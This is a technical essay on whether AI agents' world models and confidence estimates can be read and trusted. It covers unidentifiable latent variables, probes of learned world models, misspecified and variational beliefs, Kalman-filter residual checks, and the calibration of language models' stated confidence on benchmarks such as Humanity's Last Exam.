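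Some active inference researchers accept the point. Paul and colleagues write that models that rely on neural networks to scale up have "limited explainability" of how agents make decisions, especially under uncertainty. They contrast this with their own agent, which combines planning with learned habits and has named parameters for both. Its "risk" parameter rose sharply when they replaced an easy maze with a hard one. Another parameter indicated that the agent gradually came to rely more on experience than on planning. Paul and colleagues interpreted these changes themselves and left a systematic comparison with neural network agents to later work. The agent also observed the state directly in their tasks, so it had no uncertain beliefs about the world that needed explaining.

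### The same fit from different variables

Besides lacking labels, learned variables may have meanings that can't be determined from the data, because two models can fit the data equally well even when their variables mean different things. Statisticians call such variables unidentifiable.

Suppose a model describes the car with two latent variables, position p and velocity v. We scale them so that, before any observation, each follows a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1) independently of the other. A decoder turns p and v into predicted observations. Now we rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

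$$a = \frac{p + v}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{v - p}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The new variables a and b are also independent standard Gaussians, because rotating a round cloud of points doesn't change its shape. If the new decoder undoes the rotation and then applies the old decoder, the new model gives every possible observation exactly the same probability as the old one, so no amount of data can help us choose between them.

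Yet each new axis mixes position and velocity. A car with p = 1.2 and v = −0.4 now has a = 0.57 and b = −1.13. A researcher who plotted a against the car's true position would find a correlation of 0.71 and might well label a "position", although a correlates just as strongly with velocity.

The uncertainty also becomes harder to read. Suppose the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 0.1 for position and 0.5 for velocity. After the rotation, a and b both have a standard deviation of 0.36. Only the correlation between them still shows that the agent is sure of its position and unsure of its velocity, and the networks described above don't output correlations.

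This last detail weakens the argument a little. A posterior network that can't represent correlations will approximate the rotated belief badly, which raises its free energy by about 1.4 bits per observation in this example, so training would favour the original axes. That advantage disappears when the agent is equally unsure about position and velocity. Training favours whichever axes make the remaining uncertainties independent, which may not be the ones people have names for. If the car had an accurate sensor for the sum of position and velocity, training would favour a and b.

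Ueltzhöffer suggests that his choice of Gaussians without correlations leads to representations that separate the independent causes of what the agent observes. The rotation shows that this choice isn't enough to guarantee it. A designer has to add information from somewhere else:

- Labels settle the matter directly. Ueltzhöffer's first variable means position because he connected it to the position sensor.
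- Changes over time can help. Suppose gusts of wind raise the variance of the velocity from 1 to 4 and leave the position alone. In calm weather a and b are uncorrelated, but in the wind they have a correlation of 0.6. A model that must keep its variables independent in all weathers can't use the rotated axes.
- Actions can help in a similar way. The throttle changes the velocity at once and the position only later, whereas it changes a and b together. A designer who requires each action to affect as few variables as possible rules out this rotation.

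Each remedy relies on an assumption about the world, and if that assumption is wrong, the remedy can pick out the wrong axes. Even when the remedy works, the order, sign and scale of the variables may remain arbitrary. For example, velocity could be the seventh variable, with its sign reversed. Somebody still has to find and name it, but that is much easier than separating variables that are mixed together.

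The field of identifiable representation learning studies when it is possible to recover the process behind the data. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider observe that current training objectives for world models do not recover this process in practice. They suggest that the theory's assumptions may not hold for these models, or that the software may not match the theory closely enough.

### Good control from a poor model

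The experiments behind that remark tested whether learned models contain the dynamics of their environments at all. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets two conditions. Different states of the environment must produce different latent states, so that no information is lost. The model's predictions must also keep pace with the environment:

$$\hat{f}(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))$$

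Here s is the true state, a is an action, f gives the environment's next state, r maps a true state to its latent state, and f̂ is the learned prediction of the next latent state. Encoding the current state and then predicting the next latent state should give the same result as letting the environment change and then encoding its new state.

To test the second condition, they give the model a starting point and a list of actions and have it predict the latent states. They then compare these predictions with the latent states the model infers from what actually happened. They score the match with R², which is 100% for perfect predictions and 0% for predictions no better than always guessing the average. They test three models, DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWM, on three simple simulated machines, including a cart that has to swing a pole upright and balance it.

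On the cart task, a version of TD-MPC2 that received the simulator's true state earned a reward of 878 and scored 83% for predictions thirty steps ahead. Another version learned from single images, with the true velocities supplied. It balanced the pole almost as well, earning 865, but its model could hardly predict where the pole would be and scored only 5%.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider offer two possible explanations. The model may have learned shortcuts that work for this one task, or the networks that choose actions and estimate rewards may contain the missing knowledge. In either case, an auditor couldn't explain the agent's success by studying its imagined futures.

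The researchers trace the errors to two sources. Models that learn from images recover positions well but velocities less well, since a single image doesn't show motion. Models also struggle when the observations are a complicated function of the state. The researchers gave LeWM the full state of the cart after passing it through up to three layers of reversible scrambling. LeWM solved the task with zero or one layer but failed with two or three, even though the input still contained all the information it needed.

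These results are counterexamples and don't prove that learned models must fail. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider say so, though they write more bluntly in their abstract that none of the models solves the task by faithfully modelling its dynamics. A version of LeWM that they adapted to take the true state comes close to being an exception. It earned 757 on the cart task and scored 99.9% for predictions thirty steps ahead. A learned model can evidently follow the dynamics when given the right variables, but designers use learned models mostly because they don't have those variables.

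A faithful model could still be unreadable. The 45-degree rotation loses no information, and the learned prediction can be rotated to match, so a model whose axes mix the variables can meet both conditions perfectly. A simulation by Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider shows that a readable model can also be unfaithful. They used the true state as the latent state and added errors to the predictions. A probe could still recover every variable perfectly, but the predictions and the reward got worse. An auditor who had correctly named all the variables could not tell from the probe that the agent's plans were unreliable.

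### Smaller models can be harder to read

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) show mathematically that a model can make perfect predictions without being readable. They study simulated worlds in which people could test an AI agent before releasing it. The agent interacts with the world only through its actions and their outcomes, so it can't tell apart two simulations that produce the same outcomes for the same actions. A designer can therefore choose among such simulations, for instance by looking for the smallest.

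Merging states that behave identically can shrink a simulation and keep it readable, but it doesn't always produce the smallest possible model. Rosas and colleagues show that a designer can always reach the minimum by allowing some "probabilities" to be negative, as long as they all add up to 1.

The idea is easier to see in an example. There is a lamp in each of two rooms. An agent hears which lamps are on, and may then look into one room. An ordinary model needs four states to represent what the agent has heard: neither lamp, left only, right only, and both. But the model can drop the fourth state and represent "both" as

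$$1 \times \text{left only} \;+\; 1 \times \text{right only} \;-\; 1 \times \text{neither}$$

The model then correctly calculates the probability of seeing light in the left-hand room as 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the probability for the right-hand room is also 1. Because the agent can look into only one room, the model needs only three states instead of four to predict what the agent will see. But an auditor who inspected the model would find that it gives both lamps being off a probability of minus one.

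Rosas and colleagues point out that nobody can sample a sequence of states from such a model either, so it can't provide an example of what might be happening behind the outcomes. For interpretation, they recommend a model whose states are Bayesian beliefs about the original world. This model is useful for studying what an agent can learn, because it contains only what the agent could work out from its past actions and observations. It is often larger, because even a world with a few hidden states can lead to a great many beliefs. They prove that merging the beliefs that predict the same future gives the smallest model that relies only on the past. They conclude that no single world model can be best for every purpose.

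The theorem concerns simulations that people build for testing, so it applies only indirectly to the model inside an agent. It describes what the model with the fewest states may look like, but ordinary training doesn't search for that model. The theorem does rule out the argument that compressing a model enough will leave only the concepts people would recognise.

### Recovering the variables with probes

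A defender of learned models can reply that variables don't have to be named before training, because researchers can train a model and then use probes to find where it represents position, velocity or anything else.

*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (Zhang, 2026) did this with two learned simulators of Atari games. IRIS turns each image into 16 tokens and predicts the next ones with a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. DIAMOND generates images with a diffusion model, which starts from noise and removes it in steps. Zhang trained linear probes on 10,000 frames per game and took the true values from the game's memory. The table gives the best R² for Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

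| Variable | Probe on raw pixels | Probe on IRIS | Probe on DIAMOND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, horizontal position | −1.31 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Ball, vertical position | −0.48 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Paddle position | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The results for the paddle and the score show little about the models, because a probe can read both from the pixels. The ball is a better test, because a probe on the pixels does worse than always guessing the average position, so both models must have done something useful with the image. Accuracy for the vertical position is still rather poor, since an R² of 0.58 means the probe's typical error is about 65% as large as the error from guessing the average. Both models do better in Pong, a visually simpler game, where the R² for the ball is 0.97 in IRIS and 0.98 in DIAMOND.

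A probe can find information that the model never uses. To check for this, Zhang shifted the internal activations of IRIS along the direction the probe had found for each variable and measured how much the predictions changed. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of about 0.97. At the largest shift, the paddle direction changed the predictions about 16 times as much as the ball directions.

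Zhang concludes that IRIS uses these representations, but the evidence is weaker than the correlations suggest. A large enough push in almost any direction would probably disturb the predictions, and Zhang reports no comparison with random directions. The measurement also records only how much the predictions changed, not whether the predicted ball moved the way it should. A stronger test would push the "ball" direction to the right and check whether the model drew the ball further right.

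Zhang's probes also recover a position but not the model's uncertainty about it. A belief requires both, and one experiment with transformers did recover both.

### Beliefs in networks that nobody designed to have them

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in sequences from simple random processes. They built the processes themselves, so they could calculate the correct belief state after every sequence. They then looked for those belief states in the network.

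One of their illustrations shows how a belief can contain more than the next prediction. A process repeats the pattern 0, 1, then a random 0 or 1. Someone who starts at an unknown point and sees 0 then 1 knows that the next digit is the random one. Someone who sees 1 then 0 can't tell whether the next digit is the pattern's fixed 0 or its fixed 1. Both should give 0 a probability of 50%, but they hold different beliefs and should predict the later digits differently. A network that kept only its next prediction would lose this difference.

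The main experiment used a process with three hidden states. When plotted, its correct beliefs form an intricate fractal that would be hard to match by accident. Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the network's 64 internal activations to the correct beliefs, and the fractal appeared in the map's output. It was missing at the start of training and emerged gradually. It still appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest, but disappeared when they shuffled which belief went with which sequence.

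A second process allows 36 distinct beliefs, many of which lead to the same next prediction. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² = 0.95) much more closely than distances between next predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network kept distinctions that its training did not directly require.

Shai and colleagues used a linear map to read a belief state from an ordinary transformer, which seems to weaken the case for building explicit beliefs into an agent. However, they could fit the map only because they already knew the correct belief for every sequence, and nobody has that information for a household robot. Their networks were also small and only predicted symbols, so the experiment doesn't show that an agent in a complicated environment would keep an equally well-organized belief state, or act on it.

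A hand-built model keeps its advantage here, since an auditor can read "tiger on the left: 0.85" without knowing where the tiger is. A deep active inference agent has a much smaller advantage. Its designers know which part of it holds the belief, so an auditor doesn't have to search for it. Shai and colleagues had to combine the activations from every layer of their transformer to find the beliefs about their second process, because the last layer alone did not contain them. But an auditor still needs a probe and a set of correct answers to learn what the robot's 128 variables mean, just as with the transformer, even though the variables are called a posterior.

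### Choosing the names in advance

Designers can also name the variables first and let the agent learn or infer the rest. One example is an agent that manages mobile networks, described in two papers with the same short title. The longer paper, *BRAIN* (Basaran, Maier and Dressler, 2026), claims to offer "human-interpretable belief state diagnostics". The agent divides radio capacity among three services: high-speed data, connections that need very short delays, and large numbers of small devices such as sensors.

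The shorter paper, Basaran, Maier and Dressler's *BRAIN* for explainable mobile networks, shows what the operator would see. For each service, the agent displays the probability that demand is low, medium or high. In one chart, the probability for high-speed data is concentrated on high demand, spreads out when traffic drops, and then settles on medium. It becomes more concentrated again after the agent acts to gather information. A second set of charts splits the score of each chosen action into the penalty for missing performance targets and the information the agent expects to gain. The information term is largest early on, which the researchers interpret as exploration.

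This is far easier to read than 128 unnamed numbers because the designers chose and named the three levels. The agent also earned 28.3% more reward than the best of three reinforcement learning agents, so readable beliefs didn't obviously reduce its performance, although the competing agents' networks were small.

The labels may not mean what they seem to mean. Basaran and colleagues call the model deep and describe its posterior only in general terms, as a Gaussian or a single best estimate. They don't explain how either becomes a set of probabilities for three levels. They judge the charts by whether the beliefs match intuition, and don't report how often demand was high when the agent considered it high. They also didn't ask network operators to use the display.

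In the longer paper, Basaran and colleagues acknowledge that active inference's potential for built-in explainability "has yet to be concretely validated". They controlled the two devices that produced the traffic on their test network, so it would not be difficult to run a first check by comparing the displayed level of demand with the traffic those devices were trying to send.

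## Can an agent's uncertainty be easy to read and still wrong?

An explicit belief can have the wrong probabilities even when its labels are right, because the agent's generative model may not match the process that produces its observations. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification.

### A tiger agent with bad hearing

Suppose the tiger agent's model still assumes that listening is 85% accurate, but the true accuracy is 60%, perhaps because somebody has fitted thicker doors. Two sounds from the left still raise the agent's belief to 0.97. The correct probability is only

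$$\frac{0.6^2}{0.6^2 + 0.4^2} \approx 0.69$$

The agent opens the right-hand door and expects an average reward of about +6.7, but the true average is about −24. An auditor who read the agent's belief of 0.97 and knew the payoffs would agree with the choice, even though it is a bad mistake.

A single game doesn't reveal the error, because the model predicts that two sounds will usually agree. But over many games, the agent finds the tiger behind about 31% of the doors it opens, while it expects 3%.

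### Approximations that shrink the variance

Even with a correct model, the agent may report too little uncertainty if it only approximates the posterior. A common shortcut, factorised variational inference, treats the variables as independent and stores a separate mean and variance for each. The valley car and the warehouse robot both had beliefs of this form.

For a Gaussian posterior, *Beyond prediction* (2015) gives the exact size of the error. The best factorised approximation has the correct means, but it gives variable k a variance of 1/(Σ⁻¹)ₖₖ, where Σ is the true covariance matrix. For two variables with correlation r, this works out as

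$$\sigma^2_{\text{reported}} = (1 - r^2)\,\sigma^2_{\text{true}}$$

When two variables have a correlation of 0.9, a factorised belief gives each one only 19% of its true variance. An interval that should contain the true value 95% of the time then contains it about 61% of the time. This smaller variance is the uncertainty that would remain about one variable if the agent knew the other exactly, which it doesn't. In the earlier example of the car with rotated axes, each new variable had a true standard deviation of 0.36, but a factorised belief would give 0.14.

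In *The Shrinkage-Delinkage Trade-off*, Margossian and Saul (2023) prove that a factorised approximation to a correlated Gaussian underestimates its entropy, a measure of overall uncertainty, as well as its variances. As the number of variables grows, the entropy error per variable can shrink towards zero while every variance remains too small by a constant factor. An auditor who checked only the entropy per variable could therefore miss the errors in the variances.

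The shrinkage can make some predictions overconfident and others too cautious. Suppose a model has learned two effects, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.9. This happens when two inputs nearly always rise together in the training data, so the model can estimate the sum of the effects well but not the size of each one. The true variance is 0.2 for the sum and 3.8 for the difference, but the factorised belief gives 0.38 for both. The model is therefore too cautious when the inputs rise together as usual, and far too confident when one rises and the other falls.

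*Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* (Odgers, Riegler and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for linear regression. The method overestimates variance where the training data are concentrated. A test on similar data could therefore make the model look cautious, even if it is overconfident elsewhere.

### The German grid agent

A different weakness of filters with fixed noise settings is that surprising data do not make them less certain. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an active inference agent that tracks German electricity demand and adjusts generation, in order to test language models that explain its actions. The agent's belief is a Gaussian over three named quantities: the level, trend and volatility of demand. They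 trained the agent on data from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 200 hourly readings from 2019 and 2020.

The agent tracks demand well. Its mean forecast error is about 403 MW, less than 1% of the grid's capacity, compared with 2,613 MW for the baseline. But its noise settings are only 2.0 MW for the observations and 1.5 MW for hourly changes in the state.

A simpler filter shows what such settings imply. Suppose it tracks demand alone and assumes that demand follows a random walk. If P is the variance of its belief after one reading, its variance after the next is

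$$P' = \left(\frac{1}{P + 1.5^2} + \frac{1}{2.0^2}\right)^{-1}$$

The formula for the variance P doesn't use the observed readings. P settles at about 2.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 1.4 MW, and stays there whether the latest reading was 2 MW or 2,000 MW from the forecast. The filter's model implies a typical forecast error of 2.3 MW, but the agent's actual error is about 175 times as large.

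This calculation is this report's own. Raval and colleagues do not report the agent's covariance, and they may have rescaled the data, in which case the settings would not be in megawatts. The simple filter also only roughly approximates the agent. When Raval and colleagues added 600 MW to ten successive readings, the agent's estimate moved by at most 490 MW, whereas the simple filter's would have moved by almost 600 MW.

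A filter can track accurately even when its noise settings are wrong. In a linear Gaussian filter, the weight given to each new reading eventually depends only on the ratio of the two noise settings. If an engineer multiplied both by 175, the simple filter would soon make the same forecasts as before, but it would report a standard deviation of about 250 MW instead of 1.4 MW.

### Checking the residuals

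Advocates of explicit models can fairly reply that such a model predicts how large its errors should be, so an engineer can compare that prediction with the residuals, the differences between the observations and the forecasts. The standard test squares each residual, divides it by the variance the filter predicted for it, and averages the results. For a single measured quantity, the average should be close to 1. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) explains that a higher value means the filter is overconfident or biased, and a lower one means it is too cautious. For the simple grid filter with errors averaging 403 MW, the average would be at least 19,000.

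The pattern of the residuals can help the engineer find the faulty setting. According to *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023), the residuals of a correctly specified filter average zero, have the predicted covariance and are uncorrelated over time. If both of the simple filter's noise settings are too small by the same factor, the residuals are larger than predicted but still uncorrelated. If only the setting for changes in demand is too small, the filter reacts too slowly, and its residuals tend to keep the same sign from one hour to the next. There is no comparable test for a neural network that outputs only an action.

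The tiger agent's error is also easy to find. With 85% accuracy, the first two sounds should agree in 74.5% of games, but with 60% accuracy they agree in only 52%. After 100 games, a count of 52 would be about five standard deviations too low. An engineer could then calculate the 60% accuracy from the 52% agreement rate.

That last step assumes that the rest of the model is right. If the agent's hearing is 85% accurate but the tiger changes doors between sounds 46% of the time, the first two sounds also agree in 52% of games. Comparing the first and third sounds would distinguish the two explanations, because those sounds agree in 52% of games if the hearing is bad and about 50% if the tiger moves. But measuring such a small difference would take thousands of games, far more than the check needs to show that something is wrong.

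Engineers can also spoil the check by cleaning the data first. Many tracking systems ignore readings that fall too far from the forecast. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) points out that the usual test isn't valid for the readings that remain. An overconfident filter can then look consistent because it has discarded the readings that would show it is overconfident.

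Raval and colleagues suggest using a residual check to detect their false readings but did not test it, and it might not have worked well. They chose 600 MW for the attack because it is only about 1.5 times the agent's ordinary error. With the original settings, the check would raise alarms constantly. If an engineer corrected the settings to match a mean error of 403 MW, and the errors were Gaussian, errors of 600 MW or more would occur about a quarter of the time without any attack. Later residuals would also shrink as the agent's estimate moved towards the false readings.

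### Learned world models in familiar and unfamiliar conditions

Learned world models have no short list of noise settings to correct. Researchers instead estimate the models' uncertainty, for instance from how spread out a prediction is or how much several networks disagree. *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes well-calibrated uncertainty over long sequences of predictions as "largely unsolved".

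Even in familiar conditions, calibrated confidence may be a poor guide to individual errors. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *World Models That Know When They Don't Know*, trained a video model of a robot arm to estimate the probability that each small part of a generated frame is accurate. Its calibration error was low on held-out videos. Ideally, confidence would also have a strong negative correlation with actual error, but the correlation was only −0.373 in one version and −0.172 in another. Calibration does not guarantee discrimination, the ability to separate right predictions from wrong ones. For example, a forecaster who predicts a 30% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated if it rains on 30% of days, but the forecasts don't help anyone tell which days will be rainy.

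Mei and colleagues also tested the model on 50 robot recordings with unfamiliar lighting, objects and other changes. They report that its confidence stayed calibrated and that its heatmaps marked distorted parts of the video as uncertain. But the mathematical guarantee covers only conditions like those in the training data.

Calibration can fail even when only the agent's choice of actions changes. Mittal and Gupta (2026), in *Calibrated for Which Policy?*, used a fixed world model and 192 recorded transitions from a real robot arm. They used the model's past errors to build prediction sets that should contain the true outcome 90% of the time. They calibrated these sets on a mix of actions that favoured small movements and tested them on a mix that favoured large movements, where the model's errors were larger. As the two mixes moved further apart, the share of true outcomes that fell within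 the sets dropped from 90.2% to 81.6%, 69.0% and 55.0%.

Mittal and Gupta restored it to 90.9% by giving more weight to past errors from the kinds of movement common in the new mix. This correction needs examples of the new actions and assumes the world still responds to each action as before. This is a serious concern for agents that plan, because a new policy may choose actions that were rare in the calibration data.

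Predicting many steps ahead causes a different failure. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied the kind of world model used in Dreamer agents on four simulated control tasks, with five training runs per task. They measured uncertainty by how much five networks disagreed when predicting the next latent state. They then had the model predict 50 steps ahead and compared the predicted body positions with those from a simulator given the same actions.

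From unfamiliar starting points, the networks' disagreement was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, while the position errors kept growing. Berger and colleagues found signs that the imagined states drift back towards familiar regions, where the networks' predictions agree even though the real robot would be somewhere else. The model also predicted more reward than the simulator gave, so an agent could become confident in a plan that would fail. The researchers suspect that better uncertainty estimates alone won't solve the problem, though their evidence for the drift comes mainly from plots of the latent states.

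### When the world itself changes

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, trained four world models in a simulated maze and then opened a door to a room that had been closed during training. They measured how often a view of the new room received a higher uncertainty score than a familiar view. Chance is 0.5, and a lower value means that the model was usually less uncertain about the new room than about the familiar ones.

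| World model | Spread of the prediction | One-step prediction error | Wen and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| R2-Dreamer | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| EMERALD | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.96 |
| OC-STORM | 0.75 | 0.16 | 0.82 |

Disagreement among separately trained copies of DreamerV3 did even worse than DreamerV3's prediction spread, at 0.21. The prediction errors also pose a problem for residual checks. The walls in the new room looked familiar to the agent, so its predictions were sharp and its errors small, even though the layout had changed.

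Wen and colleagues' method records each prediction separately from the amount of experience supporting it. In their simplest example, doubt equals 2/(2 + N), where N is the number of times the agent has taken a particular action in a particular situation. Doubt is 1 before any experience and 0.2 after eight attempts. A standard DreamerV3 model in effect assigns N = 198 to every transition, including those absent from its experience. Their method instead trains the network to output less evidence where observed transitions don't support it.

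They also replaced the actions in imagined futures with random ones. For DreamerV3, this raised the spread of the predictions by only 3% on a walking task, while their own measure rose by 30%. The spread responded more strongly in some models, and more than doubled in OC-STORM on the same task. The results come from the method's designers and from simulations, but they show that a model's uncertainty score can move in the wrong direction.

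The size of a prediction error can also be a poor guide to whether a plan will fail. In tests by *stable-worldmodel* (2026), the prediction errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, even under strong shifts.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertain Is My Action?*, get much more information from the same errors by looking at their direction. They studied robots whose commands no longer had the usual effect, for example because a joint had slipped. For the weakest faults, the size of the errors was nearly useless, scoring 0.44 to 0.60 on the same scale as Wen and colleagues' test. A weakened motor can reduce the errors, because the robot moves less and becomes easier to predict.

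Li and colleagues' method uses the world model to calculate how each possible fault would change the prediction. It measures the model's ordinary errors in runs without faults, then compares the calculated changes with the actual prediction errors. It named the main fault correctly in 22 of 24 cases on each of two simulated tasks and in 15 of 16 on a third. On a real robot arm whose base was 10 degrees out of position, it estimated the offset at 10.1 degrees, though the joint sensors showed no fault. Correcting for the offset reduced the typical error in reaching a target from 36–38 mm to 3.0–5.5 mm.

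The world model remained an opaque network. Engineers could read the diagnosis because they had specified a small set of fault types in advance, such as rotated or weakened movements, and given each a named number. The method can detect a disturbance outside that set but not identify it.

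## Does a language model's stated confidence track whether its answer is right?

To test a language model's stated confidence, researchers can ask it questions with known answers and count how often it is right at each level of confidence. They mostly use three scores, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers N questions and states a confidence qᵢ, between 0 and 1, for answer i. Let zᵢ be 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

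Expected calibration error (ECE) measures calibration. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

The Brier score is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so it gets worse with either poor calibration or poor discrimination:

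$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} (q_i - z_i)^2$$

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where a tie counts as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(q_{\text{right}} > q_{\text{wrong}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(q_{\text{right}} = q_{\text{wrong}})$$

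Lower values are better for ECE and the Brier score. An AUROC of 1 means confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

The table shows four ways of stating confidence on 100 questions, of which the model gets 60 right.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% every time | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
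| 90% on 50 questions (45 right), 30% on the other 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.81 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.39 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The model that always states 60% is calibrated but uninformative, like the forecaster who predicts the same chance of rain every day. The model that varies between 90% and 30% is just as well calibrated but far more useful, because someone who checked only its 50 low-confidence answers would find 35 of the 40 mistakes. Its AUROC is calculated by comparing each of the 60 right answers with each of the 40 wrong ones. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,575 of these 2,400 pairs and ties in 750. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (1,575 + 375) / 2,400, or 0.81.

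The last row has the opposite problem. Its confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but anyone who trusted the stated 98% would accept all 40 mistakes. This is easier to fix, because an engineer with enough past results can replace each stated confidence with the accuracy observed at that confidence, whereas no such replacement can separate answers that all have the same confidence.

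### Where the number comes from

Researchers have several ways to get a confidence from a language model:

- They can ask for it, so that the model writes "80%" after its answer.
- They can use token probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and computes a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can average the probabilities of the tokens in the answer. They can also ask the model whether the answer is correct and calculate P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)).
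- They can ask the same question many times and count how often the model gives the same answer.

These methods measure different things. The probability of an answer's tokens is the probability that the model writes those exact words, so a right answer can look doubtful when its probability is split among several common phrasings. Measuring agreement among samples avoids this problem if researchers group answers by meaning, but it takes many times as much computation, and a model that makes the same mistake every time will look certain.

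A stated number is the easiest confidence estimate to get and read, but the model generates it the same way as the rest of its text. In the tiger problem, the program prints the same 0.85 that the policy uses to choose an action. A language model writes "85%" because those tokens are likely to follow that question and answer. They might be likely because the model has some internal estimate of its accuracy, or because people often write high round numbers in similar places, and we can't tell which from the number alone.

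A stated confidence also contains less information than a belief state. If a model is 60% confident that someone was born in 1980, we don't know how it would divide the other 40% among other years.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. The same year, Kadavath and colleagues asked models to judge an answer "true" or "false" and used the probability of each word as a measure of confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work and two findings from 2023. Tian and colleagues found that models trained with human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities, while Xiong and colleagues found that stated confidence was too high. These findings are compatible, because stated confidence can be too high and still be better calibrated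 than token probabilities.

### Confidence in answers that contradict each other

Language models may be overconfident partly because mentioning a claim in a question makes them more willing to accept it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility. A model that knows nothing about a man might state 60% confidence that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate conversation, 60% confidence that he was born in 1990.

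They looked for this effect in Qwen3-8B, a small open model, using 1,000 questions from TriviaQA. The model produced ten candidate answers to each question and judged each one separately, and its confidence was measured by the probabilities of the yes and no tokens. Only one answer can be right, so after a correction for duplicates, the confidences should add up to no more than 1. The total was often above 1, and it tended to be higher on questions that the model got wrong. Many confidences were also at or near the maximum, so no usable threshold could exclude more than about three-quarters of the wrong answers.

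Their remedy is to divide the confidence in an answer, f(c₀), by the total confidence in that answer and its alternatives:

$$f'(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\max\!\big(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c} w_c\, f(c)\big)}$$

The weight w_c is small for an alternative that repeats another one or doesn't contradict the original answer. Suppose the model gives confidences of 0.6 to 1980, 0.6 to 1990 and 0.3 to 1985. The total is 1.5, and dividing by it lowers the confidence in 1980 to 0.4. The method then averages this with the share of samples that gave the same answer. If two samples out of ten gave 1980, the final figure would be 0.3.

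The combined method's ECE was lower than the best alternative's by an average of 0.077 on TriviaQA, 0.092 on the harder SimpleQA and 0.055 on claims in generated biographies. With ten calls to the model, it also did better than agreement among 100 samples. This suggests that asking about alternatives provides information that repeated sampling does not.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin derive the formula by assuming that the model has a hidden, coherent confidence in each answer and that suggestibility multiplies it by some factor. The better calibration shows that the correction is useful, but not that a coherent confidence exists. Another of their results makes its existence doubtful. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate matched the one it rated most likely to be correct on only 592 of the 1,000 questions. On the other 408, an auditor who wanted to know what the model believed would get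 one answer by asking it the question and another by asking it to rate the candidate answers.

### Frontier models on very hard questions

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, provides the best public record of the largest models' stated confidence. Each model gives an answer and its confidence in that answer. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark reports accuracy and root-mean-square calibration error, which is the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. This measure gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

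In autumn 2026, the most accurate model on the leaderboard answered 54.8% of the questions correctly and had a calibration error of 39 percentage points. The next most accurate answered 46.5% correctly and had an error of 20 points. Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* article lists Scale's figures for several named models as of May 2026. The last column below adds each model's accuracy and calibration error to give the confidence that would produce about the same error if the model stated it on every question.

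| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Constant confidence with the same error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4 | 51 | 97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3 | 38 | 82 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6 | 50 | 91 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2 | 47 | 83 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4 | 67 | 91 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8.3 | 79 | 87 |

Calibration errors were above 80 when the benchmark first appeared, but much of the improvement since then could have come from higher accuracy, without any change in how models state confidence. If a model claimed 95% confidence on every question, its error would fall from 90 to 50 as its accuracy rose from 5% to 45%. After accounting for accuracy, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is no more cautious than far weaker models. The model with an error of 20 is an exception, since its average confidence cannot have been above about 67%. It had almost the same accuracy as Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview,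 so the difficulty of the questions does not fully explain overconfidence on this benchmark.

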